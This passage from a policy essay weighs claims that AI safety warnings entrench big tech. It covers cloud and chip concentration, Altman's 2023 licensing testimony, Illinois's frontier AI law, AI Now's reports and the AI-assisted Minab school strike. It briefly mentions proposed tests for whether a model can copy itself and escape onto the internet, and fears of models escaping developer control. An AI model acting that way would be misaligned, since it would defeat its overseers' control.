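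The FTC's commissioners drew different conclusions. Lina Khan, then its chair, said in the FTC press release that such partnerships can create lock-in and deprive start-ups of what they need. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) supported publishing the facts but objected to the staff's chapter on possible consequences, which he called speculation and advised readers to skip or read with "tremendous skepticism". He also suggested that AI might be the greatest challenge to the large technology companies since they became dominant.

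Ferguson was right about the limits of the study. The staff looked at three partnerships and five companies, and they acknowledge that they did not analyse the effect on competition. But his objection doesn't cast doubt on the contract terms, which are the most useful evidence for AI Now's case. A company can also face a serious challenge in one business while becoming more powerful in another. For example, ChatGPT can threaten Google's search engine while Google earns more from renting machines to Anthropic.

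The reasons the providers gave in the published extracts were commercial and had nothing to do with extinction. They wanted large customers, access to good models and a chance to learn how to build their own.

### Britain's inquiry into the cloud

The CMA went further than the FTC staff by assessing competition. In July 2025 it concluded that the British cloud market was not working well. Fewer than 1% of customers changed provider each year. The CMA blamed egress fees and technical differences between clouds, which make it hard to switch providers or use two together. It also found that Microsoft's licensing terms put rivals at a disadvantage, because Microsoft's software can cost customers more to run on Amazon's or Google's cloud.

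A low switching rate doesn't prove lock-in, since satisfied customers also stay, but it is stronger evidence when customers face fees for leaving and two companies take most of the spending. The inquiry group recommended that the CMA consider using its new powers over digital markets against Amazon and Microsoft. The CMA can use these powers to set rules for a company with a strong and lasting position, but only after a further investigation.

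The EU moved faster, with a Data Act that began to apply that September and will ban charges for switching cloud provider from January 2027. Google responded by dropping its transfer fees for customers in the EU and Britain who use several clouds in parallel. This suggests that egress fees were a commercial choice rather than an unavoidable cost, and that a law can remove one of the barriers without breaking up a company.

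The CMA was less concerned about the partnerships. It opened merger inquiries into Microsoft's deal with the start-up Inflection and into Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic, but closed all three. These inquiries were about whether particular deals broke merger rules, so the decisions are compatible with the finding that the cloud market as a whole works badly.

### Competition among models

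The critics' case is weakest on the models themselves. When Kak and Myers West wrote, OpenAI's GPT-4 was clearly ahead. Since then OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have repeatedly overtaken one another, often within months. Companies with real control over a market don't normally lose the lead so often.

Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, make it even harder to keep a lead. The best are usually some months behind the best closed models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model that nearly matched a reasoning model OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. Vipra and Myers West had written that competitors would have to build larger models than the current best, and that smaller models trained on a larger model's answers copied its style more than its abilities. The first claim now looks too strong, and smaller models have improved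 much more than the second implied.

Prices have fallen as well. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index estimated that the price of using a model about as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, had dropped more than 280-fold in under two years. Some of that drop comes from better chips and methods, but a monopolist could have kept the savings instead of cutting prices. Outsiders can't be sure how much of the drop will last, because rich companies may be selling below cost to win customers and may raise prices again once some competitors have gone.

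Even when last year's AI abilities are cheap to use, building next year's models is expensive. In April 2024 Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion each, and he expected $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Very few companies can spend that. If three developers each held a quarter of the market, their shares alone would contribute 1,875 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, enough to make the market highly concentrated, even if they competed fiercely and changed places every month.

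Kak and Myers West were suspicious of "open source" as an answer to these problems, partly because of who was using the term. In September 2022, ten industry associations opposed any legal liability in the EU's AI Act for developers of general-purpose models, arguing that it would harm open-source development. Their standard example was an individual building a document-reading tool, but much larger companies had the most to gain. The lobbyists were trying to avoid responsibility, as the liability claim would predict, but they appealed to small developers and innovation rather than the risk of catastrophe.

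Users of open models also still depend on the rest of the supply chain. DeepSeek trained the model behind its 2025 success on about 2,000 chips that Nvidia had made for China to comply with American export rules. A business that downloads an open model still needs machines to run it on and will often rent them from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. All three also sell access to other companies' models through their clouds, so they may lose no revenue when customers switch models.

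### Where the claim holds

The concentration claim is therefore true of lithography, advanced chipmaking and AI chips, so clearly that how the market is defined hardly matters. It also holds for cloud computing in Britain and, less strongly, worldwide. It doesn't hold for data, at least not yet. A few model developers have most of the money and the best systems, but none has stayed ahead for long.

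This finding is narrower than "There is no AI without Big Tech", the heading Kak and Myers West gave their argument. ASML, TSMC and Nvidia have the tightest control of the supply chain, and the first two rarely feature in arguments about AI extinction. If warnings of extinction were an important source of power, one would expect the companies that issue them to have more of it. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have issued the best-known warnings, work in the most competitive part of the chain, though they may still gain political influence from the warnings. Whether safety rules would shut out smaller developers is a separate question.

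The differences between the layers also affect which remedies make sense. Vipra and Myers West wanted authorities to stop cloud providers from favouring their own models, block harmful mergers, and require key suppliers to treat all customers alike. They also proposed making chips and software from different companies work together, which would weaken CUDA's hold. These measures fit the evidence well. But Vipra and Myers West also suggested separating cloud provision from chip design, so that Google, Amazon and Microsoft could not tie customers to their own chips. Those three companies are among the few with enough money and chip demand to challenge Nvidia. Forcing them out of chip design would make the cloud market a little fairer at the risk of protecting the most dominant company in the industry.

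## Sam Altman's licensing proposal and whether safety rules increase concentration

If warnings of extinction increase concentration in the AI industry, they most likely do so by frightening legislators into passing safety rules that keep out companies too small to comply. Sam Altman gave critics an obvious example on 16 May 2023, when he asked a Senate subcommittee to license his own industry.

### What Altman asked for

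Senator John Kennedy asked the three witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everybody, and to name two or three reforms. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), Altman proposed an agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also wanted safety standards, with specific tests a model must pass before release, such as one for whether it can copy itself and escape onto the internet. Independent experts would audit the results.

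Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono under oath that the models available at the time didn't need a licensing agency, but that AGI would. The prospect of much more powerful AI was therefore his stated reason for a rule that could limit who builds it. This connection is the first step in the critics' argument.

Altman said several times that he wanted to spare smaller firms. He said the pressure "should be on us" and on Google and the few other leaders, while start-ups, researchers and open-source developers worked under lighter rules. He thought the easiest threshold to set was the amount of compute used in training, but he would have preferred one based on dangerous capabilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents.

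When Senator Cory Booker asked whether corporate concentration worried him, Altman said that only a few companies would be able to build the most advanced models. He said this had dangers but also benefits, because there would be fewer companies to watch. A regulator who agreed might come to prefer a concentrated industry, even if compliance cost small firms nothing.

The other witnesses disagreed about the agency. Gary Marcus supported one but warned that regulatory capture could produce rules that achieve little except to burden the "little players". Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI instead, so at least one large, established company saw no advantage in Altman's plan. Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules himself. Altman replied that he loved his current job and offered to recommend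 other people. The exchange is a strong example for the authority claim because a senator asked the head of a company about regulating it.

### Bright lines instead of licences

That August, AI Now, EPIC and the campaign group Accountable Tech published an alternative, the *Zero Trust AI Governance Framework* (2023). The three groups accused industry leaders of playing up extinction and asking for a new agency in order to delay accountability, while lobbying privately against serious measures. They argued that regulation built mainly on audits looks strong on paper but strengthens the leading companies and overburdens small ones.

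They wanted officials to start by enforcing existing laws on discrimination, consumer protection and competition. Congress would then add bright-line rules, which ban a practice outright without case-by-case assessment. They wanted to ban emotion recognition, predictive policing, facial recognition in public spaces, and hiring or firing by software alone, among other practices. They also wanted to bar the dominant cloud providers from owning or holding a stake in large commercial AI systems, and to make companies prove that their products were not harmful. Ben Winters of EPIC told CyberScoop that the aim was to reverse the premise that companies can be trusted to regulate themselves.

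A ban has an advantage over an audit because a company of any size that doesn't sell emotion recognition can obey a ban on it at no cost. The cloud rule would also target concentration directly. But it would have cut OpenAI and Anthropic off from the investors who paid for much of their computing, and the groups didn't say who would replace those investors.

The burden of proof is harder to reconcile with the groups' concern for small businesses. They used drug approval as a model, in which roughly one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials reaches the market, although they said they were not necessarily calling for an "FDA for AI". They wanted testing before release, public documentation and annual assessments with independent audits, with no exemption for small companies. A start-up selling software to screen job applicants would have had to do all this, whereas Altman's plan would have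 required none of it. His plan would therefore have imposed lower compliance costs on small firms than his critics' plan. The critics could reasonably answer that being rejected by a start-up's software harms an applicant as much as being rejected by a large company's.

### The cost of compliance

Audits and paperwork favour large companies because much of the cost is fixed and so takes up a smaller share of their revenue. Legislators can avoid most of this effect by exempting small companies, as Illinois has done.

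Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), it covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold California and New York use. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says that only developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must hire an independent auditor each year. According to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, these large developers must also publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, while smaller frontier developers still have to report critical safety incidents.

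Suppose the plan and the audit together cost $5 million a year. The figure is invented, but any other would give the same comparison between companies.

| Company | Annual revenue | Largest training run | Cost if the law had no thresholds | Cost under the Illinois thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary start-up | $25 million | 10^25 operations | 20% of revenue | None |
| Start-up with a frontier model | $25 million | just over 10^26 | 20% of revenue | Incident reports, but no audit |
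| Growing developer | $501 million | just over 10^26 | 1% of revenue | 1% of revenue |
| Large developer | $20 billion | well over 10^26 | 0.025% of revenue | 0.025% of revenue |

Without thresholds, the start-ups would bear 800 times the large developer's burden relative to revenue. With thresholds, the growing developer bears the heaviest burden, at 1% of revenue. That is 40 times the large developer's rate, but it is unlikely to stop a company that has already grown that much.

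The training run costs much more than the audit. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If a developer achieves 40% of that, 10^26 operations take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that comes to roughly $140 million, 28 times the supposed cost of compliance. Only start-ups that can raise this much will reach the threshold, and the cost of an audit is unlikely to make them fail. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from Georgetown University's CSET, similarly argues that the supply chain and the economics of development already give established companies a clear advantage.

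The thresholds have weaknesses. As computing gets cheaper, smaller companies will cross 10^26, although the revenue test will still protect them from the audit. That test would also exempt a laboratory with $10 billion from investors and no revenue, however dangerous its model. *Mind the Gap* (2024) makes a more basic objection, that compute thresholds wrongly treat computation as a measure of what a model can do. If so, a small company could build a dangerous model without coming under the law at all.

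Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to apply frontier regulation to large developers as companies, instead of to models or uses. Illinois's revenue test partly does this. It helps competition, but it helps safety only as long as the most dangerous models come from companies with large revenues.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as a de facto national standard. Illinois's audit requirement doesn't start until January 2028, so nobody yet knows what the audits will cost or whether auditors will charge a company with $501 million in revenue as much as one with $20 billion.

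### Who may build and release models

Licensing adds costs, and officials can also refuse to grant a licence. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the best-known argument that such restrictions would concentrate power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in control. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal in this sense. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan wrote that many of these measures would require concentrating both corporate and government power and would make society less resilient.

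They mainly object to non-proliferation, the attempt to prevent misuse by keeping powerful AI in few hands. Their 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, argues that governments could partly enforce nuclear non-proliferation because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, since the main techniques are public and rivals can match the best models within months. To stop the spread, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and perhaps public access to the best closed ones, and use licences to control what anyone could release. The few companies with licences would then have the market to themselves.

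Narayanan and Kapoor also think this defence would be brittle. If someone found a way to train models cheaply, dangerous capabilities would spread suddenly through a society that had relied on keeping them scarce. They would rather invest in resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For example, governments could pay people to find and report software flaws, help hospitals and schools test their computer systems, and improve the screening of orders for synthetic biological material. They point out that programs anyone could download have for years found software flaws on a scale no human could match, and became important tools for defenders.

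The argument about concentration is convincing. A licensing system deliberately limits the number of sellers, and the US government's National Telecommunications and Information Administration found that open weights take some control of the market away from a few large developers. The argument about resilience is less certain, because a hospital with old computers may take years to fix a flaw that an attacker can exploit in an afternoon. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such places will be at real risk and that restricting access might help in the short run.

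On this point they are close to RAND's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, which argues for using access controls to gain a limited period in which to build other defences. The disagreement is over how much concentration to accept in exchange for a few months. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls a serious non-proliferation regime "both ineffective and freedom-damaging". She is a former OpenAI board member who takes the danger of misuse seriously, so this objection isn't confined to people who dismiss the risks.

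Resilience mainly addresses the misuse of AI. Someone who fears that a model will escape its developers' control has more reason to want few such models, and so to accept fewer developers. Narayanan and Kapoor avoid this problem by rejecting the usual idea of superintelligence as incoherent. Their case against non-proliferation is much weaker for readers who don't share that view.

The three states have not adopted the licensing that critics fear. Illinois requires developers to register and report but not to obtain a licence, and the frontier laws in California and New York also rely on disclosure. A developer who gives away a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations has no obligations under the Illinois law.

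### Who writes the tests

Altman told the senators that OpenAI wanted to build on the standards it had developed for releasing GPT-4, and he promised to send Kennedy a list of dangerous capabilities to test for. If a regulator required every company to pass one company's tests, that company would already know how to pass them, and its rivals would have to adapt. The tests might also leave out harms that the company preferred not to measure. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, warned that companies would "run circles around" an agency without enough money and scientific expertise.

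Illinois has dealt with part of this problem. As Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains, earlier laws relied mostly on developers' own documents, and Illinois adds independent verification. But each large developer still writes its own safety plan, so an auditor could find that a company had faithfully followed a weak one. This is a form of capture, but it doesn't shut out competitors, because they can write weak plans too. The rules are more likely to be too lenient on everyone. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the bill gives individuals no right to sue, which leaves enforcement to state officials.

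### What the companies have lobbied for

If safety rules protected the leading companies, one would expect those companies to support them consistently, but OpenAI hasn't. It asked for licences in 2023, then opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. At another Senate hearing in May 2025, Altman stressed that regulation must not slow American AI down, according to Fortune (2025). He had already warned in 2023 that bad rules could let China get ahead, so this was less of a reversal than it looks, but he was now speaking to a friendlier audience and put the warning first.

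In 2026 OpenAI moved back towards regulation. It and Anthropic apparently supported the Illinois bill, according to the technology vendor Carahsoft's summary, *Illinois SB 315 Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The state House passed the bill by 110 votes to none. That September, Reuters reported that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules. A national law could bind competitors in every state, but it could also replace stricter state laws, so whether it would restrain OpenAI depends on its provisions.

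The venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were early backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose politicians who favoured strict AI rules. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's frontier AI law. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group in February 2026. Leading the Future's backers would be unlikely to spend so much to defeat rules that they expected to protect them from competition, though some may have wanted weak national rules in place of many state ones.

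The simplest explanation is that the leading developers accept rules that burden them little and resist those that might burden them heavily. A company that already tests its models and publishes safety plans loses little under the Illinois law, and it gains if a careless rival has to do the same. This self-interest needn't shut anyone out. The record supports the critics on licensing. Fear of future AI helped put the idea before Congress, and licensing would probably have reduced the number of developers. But the record doesn't support the broader claim that safety rules increase concentration, because the states chose disclosure and audits and placed the heaviest duties on companies that were already large.

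## The 2025 report Artificial Power on AGI, investment and military use

Talk of future AI might benefit companies even if it brings them no protective regulation. In *Artificial Power*, the AI Now Institute's *2025 Landscape Report*, published that June, Kate Brennan, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West argued that it brings companies public money, land for data centres and lighter rules. In their view, both the promise and the threat of AGI help to promote the industry.

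### "The argument to end all arguments"

Brennan, Kak and West say AGI is such an abstract and absolute goal that it takes priority over every other aim. If AGI is about to arrive and can solve almost anything, almost any present harm looks acceptable. They cite Eric Schmidt, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate by arguing that people weren't set up to solve climate change together, so it was better to build data centres and try to solve it with AI.

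This belief keeps investors paying for larger models, because AGI always seems close. Governments that share it provide sites, energy and contracts because they want AGI built at home, and they hesitate to regulate because a delay might let China win. Eventually so much of the stock market and of national strategy depends on a few companies that no government dares to let them collapse. By 2025, seven technology companies made up more than 30% of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies.

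Brennan, Kak and West think extinction warnings help this process along. They write that the people most vocal about existential risk "have done as much to prop up and speed along industry development" as anyone. In their view, the warnings make flawed systems look all-powerful, imply that America must keep such systems away from China, and reduce the policy debate to a choice between speeding up and slowing down. This extends the authority claim by adding that the warnings bring the companies investment as well as getting them listened to.

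### What the report documents and what it infers

*Artificial Power* documents government support for the AI industry well. The Energy Department identified 16 federal sites for rapid data-centre construction. In April 2025, President Trump signed an order to expand coal mining, citing the electricity demand from data centres. OpenAI argued that letting AI companies train on copyrighted work was a matter of national security. Its agreement with Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, which makes AGI look more like a commercial goal than a scientific one.

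The report's claims about motive are less well supported. One heading reads that AI firms "want to be too big to fail", but the evidence under it shows only that they want subsidies and permits, as most industries do. Asking for cheap electricity, for example, doesn't show that a company plans to be rescued later.

The evidence that extinction warnings helped the industry is weaker still. The report's main example is chip export controls, but it also says that they closed a huge market to Nvidia and other suppliers. By the report's own chronology, existential risk was prominent in Washington in 2023, but public support for the industry grew most after Trump took office in 2025, when Vice President JD Vance was dismissing "hand-wringing about safety". The promise of AGI and the rivalry with China explain that support better than fear of extinction does.

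Artificial Power recounts how the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars in the 1980s on a Strategic Computing Initiative, partly because it feared that Japan would dominate AI. The programme failed to meet its own goals. Brennan, Kak and West take it as a warning about relying on scale, but it also shows that fear of a foreign rival can lead a government to fund AI without any talk of human extinction.

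*Artificial Power* expressed doubt that AGI was near. It cited a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI, and it called tests such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, poor proxies for the promised breakthroughs. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, where the best score in July 2025 was about 5%. A mathematics test still doesn't measure whether AI can cure cancer, but the report's phrase about "the shallowness of today's AI models" has aged badly. Its argument about subsidies still holds, because a government that believes AGI is close will be more tempted to pay for it.

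### The money in 2026

In the summary of *Artificial Power*, the AI Now Institute called the AI boom a bubble and wrote that "no profit-making use cases exist yet, or are even on the horizon." It noted that OpenAI had lost $5 billion while investors valued it at $300 billion, and that Anthropic had burned through $5.6 billion. The Anthropic figure is less reliable than it appears because it came from the newsletter of Ed Zitron, a persistent critic of the industry.

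Revenue has grown enormously since then. The annualised figures below are sales from a recent period, often one month, scaled up to a year.

| | Earlier figure | 2026 figure | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | $410 billion (2025) | About $725 billion | Company plans |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | Over $20 billion (2025) | Over $40 billion in August, near $70 billion in September | Press reports, the September one from unnamed sources |
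| Anthropic's annualised revenue | $14 billion (February 2026) | Over $65 billion at the end of July | One unnamed source |
| OpenAI's valuation | $300 billion (March 2025) | $852 billion in March, with $1.4 trillion sought in September | The September figure is from a Bloomberg report, not a completed deal |

The Financial Times compiled the spending figures after the first quarter, and Tom's Hardware relayed them. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their spending plans. Axios reported the higher OpenAI figure, and Reuters reported the Anthropic figure. Even if both are a third too high, *Artificial Power* was wrong to suggest that nobody would pay much for these products.

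That revenue still has to cover very large costs. If the equipment and buildings in this year's $725 billion last five years on average, they cost $145 billion a year before electricity, staff and interest. Even after such rapid growth, OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $135 billion a year on the most generous figures, which is less than the annual cost of this single year's spending. The comparison is rough, because Amazon and the others also use their data centres to sell ordinary computing and advertising, and they have many other AI customers.

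It also matters whether customers benefit enough to keep paying. McKinsey found in August 2026 that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

Borrowing adds to the risk. In October 2025, Meta sold $30 billion of bonds and arranged about $27 billion more for a data centre in Louisiana through a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl. Oracle said in February 2026 that it would raise $45 billion to $50 billion that year by borrowing and selling shares. If AI disappointed, Meta could repay its debts from advertising revenue, but Oracle would have much less money from other sources.

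The circular deals that FTC staff described have also grown. In November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft that runs on Nvidia's chips. The investment could cover at most half of the purchases, so Anthropic has to find the rest from customers or other investors. Anthropic's revenue growth makes the deal much less fragile than it would have looked when AI Now wrote its report. If that growth stopped, the deal would become fragile again, because Anthropic would still be committed to the purchases.

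### Too important to fail?

In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might "backstop" the financing of AI chips, which gave the critics unusually good evidence. She soon withdrew the word. Altman said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout and said that if one leading company failed, others would take its place.

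Sacks's reply holds if a single developer fails. Governments rescue banks because a failing bank can lose its depositors' money and bring down other banks. If OpenAI failed, its customers could move to Google or Anthropic within weeks, and its suppliers would still have the machines. The reply is weaker if the whole industry gets into trouble at once, because no healthy rival could take over and the losses would spread to shareholders and lenders. Even so, the American government let many telecommunications companies go bankrupt after the boom of the late 1990s, and their cables remained for others to use.

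Strategic importance has not guaranteed any company the government's favour. In February 2026, the Trump administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop its limits on their use for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. This suggests that the administration did not consider Anthropic too important to fail.

The public help that AI companies have received so far is meant to make them grow. Climate and Community Institute's *AI First* (2026) describes weak antitrust enforcement, faster permits and favourable treatment of the power plants that supply data centres, and concludes that they result in "a sense that AI is too strategic to fail". These policies amount to an expensive subsidy, and people who pay electricity bills bear some of the cost. The prediction that they would lead to a public rescue of the companies has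 not yet been tested.

### Biological weapons and target lists

Government contracts are another source of public money, and AI companies have become more interested in military ones. Meta offered its Llama models for national security use in November 2024. Three months later, Google dropped its ban on using its AI for weapons. Three critics connected to AI Now had already argued that people debating dangerous AI were ignoring the military market.

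In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Khlaaf, West and Whittaker argue that policymakers concentrate on whether AI could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Meanwhile, armies are using AI for intelligence, surveillance, reconnaissance and finding targets. The main rules proposed against AI-assisted weapon-making are reporting requirements above a compute threshold and limits on releasing a model's weights. Neither stops an army from adapting an existing commercial model to pick targets. When they wrote the paper, almost no model had crossed the threshold in President Biden's executive order.

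Their alternative is to control data. Companies train commercial models on huge amounts of personal information. Attackers can recover some of it by querying a model, without access to its weights, and no known method reliably removes it from a trained model. An enemy could use the model to learn about the people in the data. Attackers can also plant malicious text on websites that developers copy for training, and nobody can trace where all the data came from. Khlaaf and her colleagues conclude that it may be necessary to keep military systems separate from commercial models, and personal data out of both.

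They are right that the military uses exist. Microsoft suggested that images from OpenAI's DALL-E could help Pentagon computers recognise battlefield conditions, and the contractor Primer advertised software that writes targeting reports from public sources. The link to personal data is weaker. Their most disturbing example, Israel's Lavender system, used personal data to select people in Gaza as targets, but they acknowledge that it isn't a commercial model of this kind. An army can usually learn more about someone from intercepted calls, drones and data brokers than from the personal data a chatbot has memorised.

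The rules had a gap, but that does not establish that concern about biological weapons caused it. The Pentagon has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012, and governments often exempt their militaries from civilian regulation. Biden would probably not have put target selection under a civilian reporting rule even without that concern.

### How safe is safe enough?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) discuss how officials examine uses of AI, rather than which uses they examine. They begin with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later helped found risk analysis for nuclear power. Starr separated the job of engineers, who estimate how likely an accident is and how many people it would hurt, from that of society, which decides through its elected representatives and regulators how much of that risk to accept. For nuclear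 power, he suggested an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people.

Engineers use an agreed limit to set a target for a particular system in a particular place. They work out how the system could fail and what the consequences would be, then decide how reliable each safeguard must be. On one common scale, a level 1 safeguard may fail 1% to 10% of the times it is needed, and a level 3 safeguard 0.01% to 0.1%. Finally, they write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system meets the target in the conditions where people will use it.

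AI companies mostly test what a model can do, for example by checking whether it can help with a dangerous experiment or by looking for prompts that make it misbehave (red-teaming). Khlaaf and West object that such tests aren't tied to a particular use or an agreed level of risk. Google DeepMind's safety framework, for example, uses a safety case to help set a target, when the target should come first and the safety case should show that the system meets it. A promise that a model won't "cause large-scale catastrophe" also leaves undefined how likely a catastrophe may be and how many deaths count as one. Aviation regulators, by contrast, approve a specific design against specific requirements rather than certifying vehicles in general.

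This is the best technical argument in AI Now's work. A high score on general tests gives a commander very little reason to trust a model with a target list, and the companies' use of familiar safety terms could easily mislead an official into thinking otherwise.

Khlaaf and West overreach when they say that AI technologists have taken over decisions about acceptable deaths and that this is a sign of autocracy. Companies lobby for military contracts, but generals and politicians still choose what to buy and how to use it, and even without any help from a technologist, they may accept a risk that the public would reject.

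Their criticism also applies less to tests for weapons-related knowledge. A safety case needs a defined setting, but someone who wants to spread a virus can use a public model anywhere, and the danger comes from the model working well. It makes sense to test for this danger before release, since nobody can recall an open-weight model afterwards. In 2024, "hypothetical" was a fair description of the danger, because RAND had just found that the models of the time didn't significantly improve plans for a biological attack. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", though it judged that the model fell short of its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Khlaaf and West would rightly want outsiders to check a company's assessment of its own product, but this assessment is a reason to have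 better weapons tests alongside tests of military systems.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Trump administration first tried to blame Iranian forces, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, but weapons analysts traced the fragments to a Tomahawk, which Iran doesn't have.

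Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks in Minab and a second Iranian town, Lamerd. The finding isn't binding and falls short of the proof a criminal court would require. A White House spokeswoman replied that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights".

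The Pentagon has not released its own findings on the Iran school strike. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported in July that lawmakers wanted them made public. In mid-October, the Pentagon still described the inquiry as ongoing, although officials said it had been almost complete for several months, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A House committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the report within 30 days of completing it, but the Pentagon could delay that deadline indefinitely by never declaring the inquiry complete.

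Outsiders therefore know about the role of AI mainly from a Bloomberg investigation based on more than two dozen unnamed current and former officials, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. The officials described a simple mistake that many people had a chance to catch. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. By 2017 walls separated the two, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and children's play markings. Some intelligence analysts noticed the changes in 2019, but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base.

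Staff next used AI to prepare target lists. Their tool, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines satellite images with other intelligence, and Zee News reports that it cut hours of work to minutes. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Some staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the error. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that assess the danger to civilians, and nobody from those teams reviewed the site.

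This is close to what Khlaaf and West warned about. The staff relied on a safeguard that the supplier says it never provided. Anyone writing a safety case would have had to name who checks whether a target's record is still correct, and show how often that check fails. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of the 1,000 targets had outdated records. A check that misses one outdated record in ten would let through two of them, on average. A check that met the level 3 standard would let through at most 0.02 on average, or about one record in every fifty such campaigns. However many records were out of date, the second check would let through at most a hundredth as many as the first, on average.

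The strike gives less support to *Mind the Gap*. The Washington Post reported in March that the version of Maven used in Iran included Anthropic's Claude, so a commercial model was part of the targeting system, as Khlaaf, West and Whittaker had feared. But no published evidence shows that Claude or any other model chose the school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* makes the same point about AI in general. The reported errors also did not involve personal data in a model's training set.

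### The case for military AI

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads the command that carried out the strike, has said that AI helps his staff process vast amounts of information quickly, while people decide what to attack and when. Human control did not prevent the strike at Minab. With more than 1,000 targets in a day, a person approving each one may have time to do little more than trust the list.

A better defence is that people make the same mistake without AI. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people because outdated maps and databases didn't show that the embassy had moved there. Software could catch such errors by comparing every target with recent images, which no staff could do by hand for 1,000 sites. Before the war, for no obvious reason, nobody had asked for tools in Maven that look for reasons to reject a target. Palantir added them after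 the strike, and a person familiar with them told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies.

Khlaaf and West reject average human performance as a standard because AI fails in ways that people don't and that are hard to predict. They are right that beating a tired analyst doesn't make a system safe. But a government deciding whether to use AI also has to ask whether more civilians would die without it. Answering that requires error rates for both methods, and the Pentagon has published neither. The answer also depends on how commanders use the time AI saves them. If they had used it to check targets, AI might have saved the school, but according to Bloomberg's sources, the order for an overwhelming assault left them less time to finalise each target.

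## Lawsuits and liability bills: who answers for present harms

After the missile strike on the school in Minab, Palantir denied responsibility for the data in its targeting software. Chatbot companies have made similar denials to the families of people who died after using their chatbots, and American courts have begun to rule on those denials. These rulings, and the bills that companies have backed or fought, are the best evidence on the claim that talk of extinction helps firms escape responsibility for present harms.

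### How the framing might protect a company

In their reply to the pause letter, Gebru, Bender and their co-authors argued that describing software as a powerful mind draws attention away from its builders.

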